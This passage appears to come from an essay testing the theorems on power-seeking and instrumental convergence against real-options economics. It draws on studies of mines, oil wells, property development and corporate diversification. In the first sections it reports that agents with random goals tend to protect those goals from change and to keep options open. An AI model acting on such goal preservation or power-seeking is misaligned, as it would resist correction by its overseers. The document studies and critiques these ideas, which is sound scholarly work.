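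An option that leaves more choices open can be more dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires that settles on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing. Similarly, a founder might have to choose between selling the company to retire and staying in a market that might bankrupt it each year. Counting plans would favour staying, though few people would consider that the safer choice.

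### Options that cost something to hold

Holding an option can also create problems within the firm. Chavda (2023), in *Which Types of Investments Benefit from Retaining the Flexibility to Terminate?*, argues that when a firm keeps the right to cancel a project, its own people may treat the project differently, for example by giving it less of the firm's scarce resources.

Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 20, so a firm committed to it gains 40 on average. If the firm could cancel in time to avoid the loss, the average would rise to 50. But if good engineers avoid a project that might be cancelled, its chance of success may fall. If it fell to 35 per cent, the firm that could cancel would gain only 35 on average and would do better to commit. If the possible loss were 60 instead of 20, commitment would gain only 20 on average, so the firm would do better to keep the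 right to cancel, even with the lower chance of success.

A one-agent model could represent this effect by giving the cancellable project worse odds. But then the cancellable project's futures would no longer include a copy of the committed project's futures, and the theorems would not apply.

### One decision-maker with one goal

The theorems on optimal policies and Tarsney's results assume that whoever later chooses among the options has the same goal as whoever acquired them. Tarsney explicitly assumes that his agents are certain their preferences will not change. Basic option models similarly value an option as if the firm will use it whenever that benefits the owners.

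Suppose the managers of the flexible plant with two markets pick the best market for the owners half of the time and otherwise pick for reasons unrelated to the owners' interests. The plant then earns 7/12 a year on average instead of 2/3, and flexibility is worth 1/12 to the owners instead of 1/6. If the managers never consider the owners' interests, flexibility is worth nothing to the owners. A firm that does not abandon a failing project has a similar problem, because it has paid for a choice that it does not use.

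Managers who mean well can still fail to move resources to a better use. Levinthal and Wu (2025), in *Resource Redeployment and the Pursuit of the New Best Use*, distinguish the economic case for moving resources from how people in a company act on it. Someone has to notice that a team of engineers would be worth more in another division and have the authority to move it. If one division reports its profit margin and another its growth in customers, head office may not be able to tell which would make better use of the engineers.

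Goals can also change. A founder who expects a successor with unrelated tastes should value letting the successor choose no more than picking at random. The founder may then prefer a specialised plant that limits the successor's choices. Gallow finds that, in simple cases, an agent with random desires is more likely than not to protect those desires from change, because a later self with different desires might choose badly by the agent's current standards. Protecting goals is harder for a firm than for a single agent, since shareholders can sell to new owners and boards can replace chief executives.

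### Rivals who can move first

The value of waiting depends heavily on whether anyone else can take the opportunity. In the earlier example of a pump-motor plant, building at once was worth $600,000 and the right to wait a year was worth $773,000. Suppose a rival has the same right and the market has room for only one plant. If both firms build at once, or both wait, a coin toss decides which gets the market, and the loser pays nothing. The table shows the value to the motor firm in thousands of dollars.

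| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Motor firm builds now | 300 | 600 |
| Motor firm waits | 0 | 386 |

The motor firm gains more by building now whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same figures. Both therefore build, and each has a position worth 300, although each would have 386 if both waited. With ten firms instead of two, an agreement to wait would be worth 77 to each, so any firm that could gain more than 77 by building now would have reason to break it. Such competition pushes firms towards building as soon as a plant is worth slightly more than it costs.

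McDonald and Siegel's investment threshold can include a rival only as a fixed yearly chance of losing the opportunity. In the motor firm's case, that chance depends on what the rival expects the firm to do, so the analyst has to work out both decisions together.

### When an extra option weakens a firm

In a Markov decision process with one agent, adding an action can't lower the value of the best policy, because the agent can ignore the new action. But adding one can hurt the agent if a rival can see it.

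Suppose the motor firm already makes pump motors and a rival is deciding whether to enter. The market is worth 50 million dollars to a single firm, but if both firms are in it, each loses 10 million. If the motor firm has a flexible plant, it can switch to washing machines and earn 20 million, but if its plant is specialised, it would lose 40 million by leaving.

```
flexible plant:     if the rival enters, the motor firm leaves (+20 beats -10)
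                    so the rival enters, and the motor firm earns 20

specialised plant:  if the rival enters, the motor firm stays (-10 beats -40)
                    so the rival keeps out, and the motor firm earns 50
```

The ability to leave costs the motor firm 30 million. Promising to stay would not help, because the rival can work out that the firm would break the promise.

Wibbens, Dickler and Folta study this problem in *When to Burn Your Ships*, using a model in which flexibility also has its usual benefits. The title refers to Hernán Cortés, who had nine of his twelve ships destroyed to change how hard the Aztecs expected his men to fight. The paper was published as *The Value of Resource Redeployability in the Face of Committed Rivals*.

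Two firms start with no resources in a market and decide in each period how hard to work at expanding or withdrawing. Faster changes cost more, and random shocks add or remove resources. Both firms maximise the value of their future cash flows, discounted at about 10 per cent per period, and the model has no final date. A focused firm can only buy and sell resources externally, while a diversified firm can also move them to and from its other businesses. In equilibrium, each firm's plan is the best reply to the other's.

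The model measures competitiveness from 0, where the firms' products are so different that neither affects the other, to 1, where the products are the same. The comparison is between a diversified firm facing a focused rival and a focused firm facing the same kind of rival. Three effects appear as competitiveness rises:

- At low levels, the diversified firm is worth somewhat more, because it can expand more efficiently.
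- At intermediate levels, its advantage grows. Its faster expansion lowers the focused rival's profits, so the rival invests less, which makes further expansion more profitable.
- Above about 0.7, the advantage falls steeply and becomes a large disadvantage. The market now tends to have a single winner. The focused firm cannot leave cheaply, so it invests heavily, and the diversified firm does better to withdraw.

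The turning point comes at a lower level of competitiveness if resources are expensive or if firms can easily buy and sell them outside the firm. More uncertainty makes redeployability more valuable below the turning point but does not visibly move that point. Diversified firms may also bear the costs of communication between divisions and of managers' efforts to influence head office. The disadvantage begins sooner if such costs make the businesses less productive together than apart, and later if the businesses can share a brand or patents.

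Wibbens and colleagues give the example of Google Plus, the social network Google launched in 2011. Facebook had no other market and fought hard, while Google could move its people to Android and had largely left social media by 2014. The case fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that users did not want to leave a network their friends were already on.

The model assumes that each firm knows exactly how easily the other can move its resources. A rival that cannot tell whether a plant is flexible has no reason to treat its owner as less committed. The model also has only two firms, so the figure of 0.7 is not an estimate for any real industry. The general point doesn't depend on that figure, as the simpler example with two plants shows.

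Rivals can also change how firms respond to uncertainty. A single firm usually has more reason to prefer flexibility when uncertainty is greater. In *Inflexible Repositioning*, Cong and Zhou (2020) model two firms that choose a market position and can change it later. When demand is uncertain enough, one firm commits to never moving and the other stays flexible. Someone who saw only the first firm might think it didn't understand the value of options.

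### POWER with more than one player

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos) extends the theorems' measure to several agents. It defines a player's POWER as the best reward the player could expect if the others kept their present strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals. On a team project, a member's POWER is highest when the others do whatever that member wants and lowest when they do the opposite.

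The main result is that in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' POWER adds up to at least the total reward available. The sum equals that total exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

Suppose the motor firm and a rival each choose to launch a product in the north or the south. The motor firm wins a contract worth 1 if the regions differ, and the rival wins it if they match. If both always choose the north, the rival wins every time. But the motor firm could win every time by going south if the rival stayed in the north, so each firm has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 1/2 on average, and the total falls to 1.

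When a player improves its strategy, its own POWER stays the same, but the others have fewer mistakes to exploit. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. A reader commented that the theorem formalizes the fairly obvious idea that better play leaves opponents less able to get what they want. The theorem also has limited application to firms, because they often create new demand or supply each other, and in those cases one firm's gain need not be another's loss. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may still let its competitors survive, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

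Because Stavrianos's measure holds the other players' strategies fixed, it can show that power is scarce but not that an extra option can hurt the player who has it. In the two-plant example, the flexible plant hurt its owner because the rival saw it and changed plans.

### The assumptions compared

The table sets the main assumptions beside the position of an ordinary firm.

| Assumption | Which theorems need it | Do option models share it? | How firms stand |
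|---|---|---|---|
| The onlooker does not know the goal | The counts of goals in Turner and colleagues and most of Tarsney's results, but not interiority | No. The goal is value to the owners, and the market is uncertain | Partly met. Profit matters to nearly all firms, and onlookers often know more than that |
| No known cost attaches to the larger branch | Turner and colleagues. At γ = 1, one-off costs stop mattering but yearly costs do not | No. They subtract the option premium | Rarely met. Firms usually have an estimate of the price before they decide |
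| Delay costs nothing | Theorem 6.13 and Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 allow impatience but require matching timing | No. They discount later income | Not met by firms that discount or expect to close |
| Time has no end | Turner and colleagues, but not Benson-Tilsen and Soares or Tarsney | Some do, such as McDonald and Siegel's | Roughly met by long-lived firms, but not by funds and projects with a closing date |
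| One decision-maker keeps one goal | All of them | Usually | Often not met where owners and managers differ or leadership changes |
| Unused options cost nothing to hold | Benson-Tilsen and Soares for resources. In Turner and colleagues, a known upkeep cost breaks the count | Some do, but a model can include upkeep | Rarely met. Options need maintenance and attention, and may weaken commitment inside the firm |
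| No rival responds to the agent's options | All of them, unless the model already includes the rival's responses | The basic models do. Wibbens and colleagues do not | Most nearly met by firms with patents or very different products, least by close competitors |

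## Investment records: whether firms wait, switch and close as option models say

Gold mines, oil wells and blocks of flats differ in how much it costs to undo a decision, how much prices vary and how many rivals are nearby. Researchers have used these differences to test option models against firms' actual decisions. Most studies find that firms respond in the direction the models predict, but few have tested whether they respond by as much as the models predict.

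### Uncertainty, bad news and expensive credit

The main difficulty is that uncertainty often comes with other reasons not to invest. The pump-motor plant from the earlier examples costs 1,600 (in thousands of dollars) and normally earns 200 in its first year. The table shows four situations the motor firm might face.

| Yearly profit after the first year | Interest rate | Gain from building now | Gain from waiting a year |
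|---|---|---|---|
| 220 or 180, equally likely | 10% | 600 | 545 |
| 300 or 100, equally likely | 10% | 600 | 773 |
| 130 for certain, and 130 in the first year too | 10% | −170 | 0 |
| 220 or 180, equally likely | 20% | −400 | 0 |

The firm builds now only in the first case. In the second it waits because the market is uncertain, in the third because it has had bad news, and in the fourth because credit is too expensive. Someone who sees only that the firm has not built a plant can't tell which reason applies, and in a recession all three may apply at once.

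With data on prices, costs and interest rates, a researcher can look for the part of a firm's behaviour that only uncertainty explains. For example, if the price of the plant falls to 1,400, the firm with bad news builds immediately and gains 30, while the firm in the uncertain market still does better to wait.

### Gold mines that stay shut

Gold mines are a good place to test irreversibility because closing and reopening a mine both cost money. An owner might keep a working mine open until gold falls to 280 dollars an ounce, but leave a closed mine shut until gold reaches 400. Between those prices, whether the mine is open depends on whether it was open before, which economists call hysteresis. When the gold price is more volatile, the two thresholds move further apart, because the owner wants to be surer before paying to switch.

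In *When are real options exercised* (1999), Moel and Tufano followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Gold fell from about 470 dollars an ounce to 330 between 1988 and 1993, and the share of undepleted mines that were shut for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. They estimated how the chance that a mine is open depends on the gold price, the mine's costs and whether it was open the year before. An average mine had a 91.5 per cent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, compared with 16 per cent if it had been closed.

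An increase of one standard deviation in the volatility of gold raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94 per cent, about as much as a 20-dollar rise in the gold price would. If volatility were only a sign of hard times, owners would close more mines when it rose. The result also counts against a simpler rule, under which owners recalculate a mine's expected profit each year and close it if the figure is negative. Volatility plays no part in that calculation, so it should not affect closures.

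The evidence on closed mines is weaker. Higher volatility seemed to keep them shut, as the model predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the sample contained only ten reopenings for economic reasons. Moel and Tufano had no direct figures for the cost of closing or reopening a mine, so they used its construction cost and whether it was underground as proxies. Neither had a clear effect. Hysteresis suggests that irreversibility matters, but this more direct test did not confirm it. Moel and Tufano claimed "strong support" for the option model in the draft but called it "a useful descriptor" in the 2002 journal version.

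A mine was also more likely to stay open if its owner had other mines. We might expect the opposite, since a firm with several mines can move managers from a closed mine to another. In one version of the estimates, a mine open the year before had a 65 per cent chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, and 37 per cent if it was the owner's only one. Mines were also more likely to stay open when the owner's other mines had low costs. It made no difference whether those other mines were in the same state or province, which counts against shared processing plants as the explanation. Moel and Tufano suspect that the cause is how these firms allocate capital internally. Profits elsewhere may let managers put off an unpleasant closure, in which case the owners are paying for an option to close that managers don't use.

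### Oil wells and the size of the response

Moel and Tufano tested only the direction of gold mine owners' responses, because they did not calculate the best closing price for each mine. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested the size of the response using oil wells in Texas. A firm cannot recover the cost of drilling a well, but if it waits, the oil stays in the ground.

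For each month, Kellogg's model takes the oil price, its expected volatility and the daily cost of hiring a rig. From these it calculates how many barrels a well must yield per dollar of drilling cost for drilling now to be better than waiting. Kellogg compared the results with the timing of 1,150 wells that firms drilled between 1993 and 2003. He also estimated how strongly firms responded to changes in volatility, where 0 means they ignored the changes and 1 means they responded exactly as the model prescribes.

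Firms responded to changes in volatility about as much as theory prescribes, and Kellogg calculated that a firm that ignored these changes would have lost a significant amount of money. But in the versions of the model that put the response near 1, the ideal value, Kellogg roughly tripled the standard errors to allow for uncertainty about how firms forecast the oil price. The true response could therefore have been somewhat weaker or stronger than theory prescribes.

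Kellogg measured expected volatility from the prices of oil options, contracts that cost more when traders expect larger price movements. This measure explained drilling better than past price movements did, which suggests that firms were looking ahead. The model includes the oil price and rig costs separately, so the estimated effect of volatility does not include the effect of a fall in the price. But volatility was much higher after 1999 than before, so anything else that held back drilling in those years, such as tighter credit, could still affect the estimate. Each field had a single operator, so the test does not cover the effect of rivals.

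Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, also found that uncertainty reduced drilling in the shale era. They used weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012. Drillers can hardly change the oil price within a week, so an association between drilling and prices in weekly data is less likely to come from drilling affecting prices.

### Building sites with and without rivals

If rivals make waiting less valuable, uncertainty should delay investment less where a firm has more rivals. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, tested this with 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. For each month, they estimated the chance that a developer would start building on a site if it had not already done so.

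When the volatility of local condominium prices rose by one standard deviation, this chance fell by 13 per cent, about as much as it would after a 9 per cent fall in prices. Bulan and colleagues controlled for current prices, expected price changes and interest rates. They cite Cunningham's study of Seattle, which found a similar fall of 11.3 per cent.

Developers might also dislike volatility because they dislike risk. Many in Vancouver were small local firms that could not insure themselves against a fall in local prices. A cautious developer would want a higher return from a riskier project even if waiting had no value. Bulan and colleagues argue that the number of rivals can distinguish the two explanations, since a developer's dislike of risk alone should not depend on how many rivals it has.

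They counted the other projects that developers would start within one kilometre of each site over the following four years. For a site with the average number of these projects, 23, a one-standard-deviation rise in volatility lowered the chance of building by 13 per cent. For a site with 50 per cent more, it lowered the chance by 9 per cent. For the 5 per cent of sites with the most potential competitors, volatility made almost no difference. The number of rivals had no clear effect by itself. Developers also built sooner when they expected prices to fall quickly, which fits the economist Steven Grenadier's model, in which neighbours race to build first.

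The test is good but not conclusive. Most developers set up a separate company for each project, so Bulan and colleagues could not identify the developer behind each one. Large developers with projects in many cities would have worried less about local prices. If they tended to build where there were many other sites, risk aversion could explain part of the pattern.

The effect was smaller than the simplest option model predicts. A one-standard-deviation rise takes the volatility of prices in a typical neighbourhood from roughly 19 to 28 per cent a year. With interest and the payout both at 4 per cent, this would raise McDonald and Siegel's investment threshold by about a third, which should discourage building as much as a 25 per cent fall in prices. The estimated effect was equivalent to a 9 per cent fall. Developers had good reasons to respond less than the model predicts, because they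 had rivals and bursts of high volatility did not last. The result supports the prediction that volatility discourages building, but it does not establish whether developers waited for the right length of time.

### Manufacturers with many plants

Waiting is harder to observe in large companies, because they own so many plants and machines that hardly any company reports a year without investment. Bloom, Bond and van Reenen (2007), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, therefore looked at how much firms increase investment when their sales rise. A firm that cannot resell its machines for what it paid should increase investment less for the same rise in sales when the future is less certain.

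Bloom and colleagues studied 672 listed British manufacturers from 1972 to 1991 and measured uncertainty by how much a firm's share price moved from day to day. Investment in the first year typically responded half as much to a change in demand at the upper quartile of uncertainty as at the lower quartile. To check that their method could detect this effect in company accounts, they first tested it on simulated firms, each with 250 production units and machines that lost 20 or 50 per cent of their value on resale.

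This design deals with bad news by comparing how firms respond to the same change in sales. It also allows for cash flow, which would capture at least some of the effect of tight credit. Bloom and colleagues also divided uncertainty into a part common to all firms in a given year, a part constant for each firm, and a part specific to a firm in a given year. The last part was the most informative. That makes a recession or banking crisis a less likely explanation, because either would affect all firms and should appear mainly in the first part. But a firm that loses its biggest customer may have a volatile share price and a good reason to invest less before the loss shows up in its sales.

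The results for real firms are consistent with irreversibility but do not prove that it was the cause. Uncertainty also weakened the response in simulations where firms could resell machines at full price but fast expansion was disproportionately expensive. When each expansion instead had a fixed cost, uncertainty strengthened the response. Bloom and colleagues found no clear long-run effect of uncertainty on how much capital firms owned, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

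*Business investment, cost of capital and uncertainty in the UK*, a Bank of England paper, addresses the credit problem more directly by estimating the cost of capital and uncertainty separately for each firm. Both mattered for investment between 2000 and 2015, so expensive finance does not explain the whole effect of uncertainty.

Firms can also switch to resources that are easier to give up if demand falls. In a US Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 manufacturing plants, those with greater uncertainty invested less but used more rented equipment and temporary workers. Bad news alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would also give plants reason to cut back on rented equipment.

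### When firms do not wait

Uncertainty does not always delay investment. Slade (2018) studied when firms open copper mines and found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the price at which many mines went ahead.

One possible reason is the time it takes to build a mine. Suppose an owner can spend 10 million dollars now to start a mine and 90 million in three years to finish it. If the finished mine is equally likely to be worth 110 or 90 million, starting gains nothing on average, because the owner spends 10 million for an even chance of gaining 20 million. If it is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50 million, the owner has an even chance of gaining 60 million and can otherwise abandon the mine, so starting gains 20 million on average (ignoring interest). Starting creates an option to finish the mine instead of using an option up. Delay can also be expensive, because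 an owner who waits for the copper price to rise before starting might have nothing to sell until the boom is over.

Firms also watch each other. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied natural gas wells and found that a firm was much more likely to drill after its peers had drilled. Peers' decisions explained drilling about as well as volatility did. Since firms might drill at the same time only because they have heard the same good news, the study looked for local changes that affected peers' projects for outside reasons. A firm may learn from a neighbour's well whether its own site is promising, which gives it another reason to wait. Basic option models leave this out because they assume that news arrives from the market regardless of what other firms do.

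### Tariffs in 2025

In 2025, an index of uncertainty about American trade policy, based on how often newspapers wrote about the subject, reached the highest level in its 40-year history. That April, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked nearly 1,000 executives how uncertainty about tariffs, taxes, regulation and other policies had affected their plans (*Uncertainty over Trade Policy Will Cut Hiring and Investment, Say Business Execs*, 2025). According to Equitable Growth's *Uncertainty created by ever-changing tariff policies harms U.S. economic growth*, 45 per cent expected to scale back capital investment over the next six months because of policy uncertainty.

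Although the question is about the effect of uncertainty, executives may not be able to separate it from the effect of the tariffs themselves. A manufacturer may be paying more for imported steel and also be unsure what steel will cost next year. The answers also describe plans, which firms can change.

In June the bank asked executives how long the uncertainty would last, and the Atlanta Fed's *How Long Will Tariff-Related Uncertainty Last* (2025) reports that they were split. In option models, the answer can determine whether a firm should wait. Suppose the pump-motor plant will earn an average of 200 a year until the market settles, and either 300 or 100 a year after that. If the market settles in three years, waiting is worth 639 and building now is worth 600. If it takes four years, waiting is worth 581, so the firm should build at once. Two firms with otherwise identical prospects could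 therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about when the market will settle.

Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues, in *Trade Policy Sentiment*, compared companies' remarks about tariffs on investor calls with their later investment. Across 1,812 firms, those that spoke more negatively had weaker investment growth in 2025 relative to 2024, and the relationship was about twice as strong among the top 100. The comparison uses actual spending, but negative remarks can reflect higher costs as well as uncertainty, so it does not isolate the value of waiting. About two thirds of the firms that spoke negatively about tariffs still planned to invest. Some of them planned to adapt their supply chains, so for them tariffs were a reason to switch suppliers or production sites rather than wait.

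### Many firms, roughly one goal

These studies support the price reading of firms' behaviour better than the convergence reading. Owners of wells and building sites gave up early income to keep their options open, and they waited longer when those options were worth more. Bulan and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Quigg, which estimated that the option to wait made up about 6 per cent of the value of undeveloped industrial land in Seattle.

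The theorems would not have helped an onlooker predict these changes. When the gold price becomes more volatile, only the odds of different prices change, and a mine's owner can still open, close or abandon the mine. Volatility also gives the owner a reason to leave the mine as it is, whether open or closed, so the response is not a general move towards positions with more choices.

The records cannot show what most possible goals would favour, because the firms all have roughly the same goal. The 285 gold mines differed in their costs, reserves and locations, but their owners all wanted to make money. An orbit in Turner and colleagues' sense would also include owners who preferred a flooded mine to a working one, and the data include no such owners. Even if every firm kept its options open, this would show only that doing so is good for profit.

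A better test would compare organisations that have different goals but face the same choice. For example, a government might run a mine to preserve jobs, while shareholders run a similar mine for profit. If both paid to keep the same options open, that would be some evidence for the convergence reading, but both owners need a working mine, so their goals are far from a random sample.

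## Market records: whether diversification adds value, and for whom

Share prices can be used to test whether diversification benefits a firm's owners. The owners gain if the firm is worth more than separate firms in the same businesses would be. Studies in the 1990s found that diversified firms were worth less. Later researchers traced much of the gap to the choice of comparison firms.

### How researchers compute the discount

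Nobody can observe what a division would be worth as a separate firm, so researchers estimate it from single-business firms in the same industry. The usual method comes from *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (Berger and Ofek, 1995). Suppose the motor firm sells pump motors and lift motors, and its shares and debt are worth $560 million together. The table shows estimates of what its two divisions would be worth separately, in millions of dollars.

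| Division | Sales | Value per dollar of sales at the median single-business firm | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump motors | 300 | 1.50 | 450 |
| Lift motors | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Both | 500 | | 650 |

The firm's excess value is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual value to the estimate, or ln(560/650) = −0.15. The firm is worth about 14 per cent less than the estimate, and this shortfall is its diversification discount. Industries are defined by the US government's Standard Industrial Classification, in which four digits identify a narrow industry and the first two a broad group. If a narrow industry has fewer than five single-business firms, the researcher uses a broader one.

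*Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance* (Lang and Stulz, 1994) found that diversified firms had a lower Tobin's q than comparable portfolios of single-business firms throughout the 1980s. Berger and Ofek put the average loss at 13 to 15 per cent of value between 1986 and 1991. The loss was smaller when a firm's divisions belonged to the same two-digit industry group. They found that firms lost value partly by overinvesting and by using strong divisions to support weak ones, while tax savings offset a little of the loss.

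*Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, by Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, reports that, by these methods, the diversified firms that sold at a discount had lost a total of over $800 billion in 1995. If the loss was real, anyone who could buy such firms cheaply and split them up could have made a large profit.

### Firms that were already cheap

Firms choose whether to diversify, and those that do may already be in trouble. In Gomes and Livdan's model, this selection is enough to cause a diversification discount, even though every firm acts in its owners' interests. Lang and Stulz found that firms that diversified had already performed worse than firms that did not.

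Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, corrected for differences between firms that diversify and firms that don't, using three statistical techniques. One compares each firm with itself over time, and the other two allow for how likely each firm was to diversify. The discount always shrank and sometimes became a premium. In the working-paper version, Campa and Kedia (1999) also studied firms that later cut back to fewer businesses. These firms were not a random sample either, so a high value after refocusing doesn't prove that refocusing caused it.

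An acquisition can create a diversification discount without destroying value. If a firm pays 80 million for a lift maker worth 80 million, but the industry benchmark implies 100 million, the buyer takes on a discount of 20 million. *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (Villalonga, 2004) reports that Graham and colleagues attributed half or more of the discount to divisions that were already valued below their industry benchmarks when their buyers acquired them.

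The selection argument is sound, but it may explain less than these results imply. In *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, Hund, Monk and Tice repeated one of these corrections for selection on a much larger sample of American firms. They matched firms that diversified with similar firms that did not, compared the changes in their values, and found that the traditional discount hardly shrank.

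### What counts as one business

Most studies of the diversification discount identify a firm's businesses by the segments it reports in its accounts. From 1989 to 1996, the period Villalonga studied, a firm had to report a segment only if it made up at least 10 per cent of sales, assets or profits, and it could combine related products in one segment. Villalonga instead used a census database that lists the industry and number of employees of nearly every American workplace.

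The same firms averaged 1.7 segments in their accounts and 7.9 businesses in the census data, where at least one firm had 133. Switching to the census data moved about 43 per cent of the sample from single-business to diversified. It also reversed the main result. The excess q of diversified firms was 0.18 lower than that of single-business firms with segment data, but 0.28 higher with census data.

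Villalonga could not rule out two explanations. One is that there may be a discount for unrelated diversification and a premium for related diversification. Firms group related activities together, so segment data mainly capture diversification into unrelated industries, and only the census data would pick up the premium. The other is that managers may arrange their segments to hide profitable activities from competitors, which would make the firm look weak beside the benchmarks. Among firms that reported a single segment but had several businesses, 81 per cent reported an industry code that did not match their largest business, even at the broadest level of classification.

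Few listed firms operate in one narrow industry, so a third of the census benchmarks had to use a whole sector, such as manufacturing. When Villalonga excluded the affected firms, the premium fell to 0.18. Among firms that only manufactured, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The sign of the result therefore depends on how the researcher divides a firm into businesses, much as the count of an agent's options depends on how a modeller divides the world into states.

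### Large old firms and small young ones

Hund and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the traditional discount. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for large, old firms than for small, young ones, perhaps because a young firm may still grow quickly. Diversified firms tend to be large and old. In data from 1977 to 2016, on average they had about 15 times the sales of their benchmark firms and were 13 years older.

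This difference is enough to produce a discount. A typical firm with sales of 400 million dollars is worth 1.60 dollars per dollar of sales, while one with sales of 200 million is worth 1.78. If a diversified firm has two divisions with sales of 200 million each, comparing it with two single-business firms of that size will show a discount of 10.7 per cent, even if investors don't care how many businesses a firm runs.

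Hund and colleagues tested this by replacing each diversified firm with a single-business firm of similar size and comparing that firm with several smaller ones. Even these undiversified replacements showed a discount of 10.6 per cent. The diversified firms showed a discount of 15.2 per cent, but the difference came mostly from very small firms and was not statistically significant among firms with sales above 250 million. The traditional discount also stayed at around 11 per cent when Hund and colleagues changed the benchmark firms' industry codes.

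Hund and colleagues then compared diversified firms with single-business firms of similar sales and age, whatever their industry. Diversified firms sold at a premium, but it was no longer significant after further controls. Ignoring industry is a risk, since a firm that is half retailer and half technology company should not have a retailer as its only benchmark. They found signs of this problem when they also matched on the firm's main industry group. The premium was about 4 per cent for firms with all their divisions in one group, and about 10 per cent for those with at least one division outside it.

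Each method was weighted using daily share returns. If a benchmark resembles a diversified firm, their shares should rise and fall together. The benchmarks matched on size and age received about two thirds of the weight, and the industry benchmarks one third. On this weighted measure, diversified and single-business firms were worth almost the same.

This is the most convincing estimate of the average, because it explains why earlier researchers kept finding a discount. But it doesn't show what would happen to a particular firm if it entered a second business. An average of zero can also result from large gains at some firms offsetting large losses at others.

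### When and where diversification pays

Some of the gain from diversification probably comes from using one division's cash to fund another. Suppose the lift division has a project that costs 50 million and is worth 60 million. A separate lift maker could borrow the money in an ordinary year but might find no lender in a credit crisis. The motor firm could still fund the project during the crisis with cash from its pump division, and gain the 10 million.

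Kuppuswamy and Villalonga's 2016 study, which Hund and colleagues discuss, found that diversified firms gained value relative to single-business firms when outside finance became scarce in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Hund and colleagues found the same rise using both the traditional measure of relative value and their own. Over their whole period, however, the traditional measure was highest around 1998 to 2000, when finance was plentiful. Their own measure was lowest in those years and highest at the height of the recession, which better fits the idea that diversification is worth more when finance is scarce. But the low point may have had little to do with credit, since investors were then paying very high prices for young single-business firms.

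In *Dissecting Conglomerate Valuations*, Boguth, Duchin and Simutin (2022) estimate each division's q without using single-business firms as a benchmark. They find that these estimates differ considerably from the q of single-business firms in the same industries and respond differently to economic shocks. They attribute these differences partly to the divisions' access to funds from elsewhere in the firm, which an independent firm making the same product lacks.

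The gains also depend on competitors. *Conglomerate Industry Choice and Product Differentiation*, which compares the wording of companies' product descriptions, finds that diversified firms sold at a premium when their products were distinctive and their industries profitable, and at a discount when single-business firms could easily offer the same products. *Product market competition and the value of diversification* finds that diversification is worth more to firms that operate mainly in concentrated industries. Both results are consistent with Myers's point that an option is worth little if everyone has it. They also fit the model by Wibbens and colleagues, in which the ability to leave a market becomes a disadvantage against close competitors.

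### Does a second business create options or use them up?

A firm that enters a new business exercises one growth option and may gain others. If the motor firm moves into lifts, it no longer holds the option to enter lifts, but it may learn enough to enter escalators later. In de Andrés, de la Fuente and Velasco (2017), in *How is corporate diversification coded into Real Options language?*, the value of exercising the first option is

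```
value of entering lifts = value of the lift profits, less their cost
                        + value of new options, such as escalators
```

Firms mostly diversify to exploit skills they already have, so the option they use up is usually worth more than the new options they gain. But a firm that runs many businesses may become better at finding opportunities and at moving skills between divisions. De Andrés and colleagues therefore expected the value of growth options to fall with the first few businesses and rise with later ones.

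They tested this on 818 American firms between 1998 and 2010. They measured growth options by the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value, on the reasoning that investors pay extra for what the firm could do next. The estimates formed a U, with the lowest point at about 4.4 segments. The coefficients give these differences from a firm with one segment:

| Number of segments | Change in market-to-book ratio |
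|---|---|
| 2 | −0.60 |
| 4 | −1.18 |
| 5 | −1.16 |
| 7 | −0.52 |

The estimated ratio stays below that of a single-business firm until nearly eight segments, and no firm in the sample had more than seven. The average firm had two, so for most firms in the sample, adding a business was associated with fewer growth options. The direction of these estimates is more credible than their size, since the average q in Villalonga's sample was only 1.8.

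Related businesses followed the opposite pattern, with growth options most valuable at a moderate degree of relatedness. The index de Andrés and colleagues used is higher when a firm divides its sales more evenly among narrow industries in the same broad group. The peak, at 0.31, corresponds to a firm with one main business and a related sideline that brings in about a tenth of sales. Two equally large related businesses score 0.69, where the estimated benefit is gone. Related businesses share skills, which makes further expansion cheaper, but they also tend to duplicate each other's growth options. De Andrés and colleagues expected both effects to be stronger in firms with many businesses but found them weaker.

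The main doubt is whether the ratio of market to book value measures growth options. The ratio is close to Tobin's q, so a finding of "fewer growth options" may partly restate the diversification discount. A firm with a famous brand also has a high ratio even if it has no plans to grow. De Andrés and colleagues obtained similar results using the skewness of share returns, reasoning that options give shareholders a chance of large gains with limited losses. They also allowed for the possibility that growth options influence the decision to diversify. But they took the number of businesses from segment data and did not match firms by age, so the criticisms by Villalonga and by Hund and colleagues still apply.

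If the estimates are right, counting a firm's businesses is a poor way to measure how many options it has. A firm entering its second business is more like an agent using one of its existing options than an agent gaining new ones.

### Managers who want safer jobs

Shareholders can spread their risk, but a chief executive usually has one job and can't spread the risk of losing it. Suppose each of two businesses has an even chance of failing, independently of the other, and the chief executive is dismissed only if all the firm's businesses fail. Adding the second business cuts the chance of dismissal from 1/2 to 1/4. The chief executive may want to buy it even if it costs shareholders more than it is worth.

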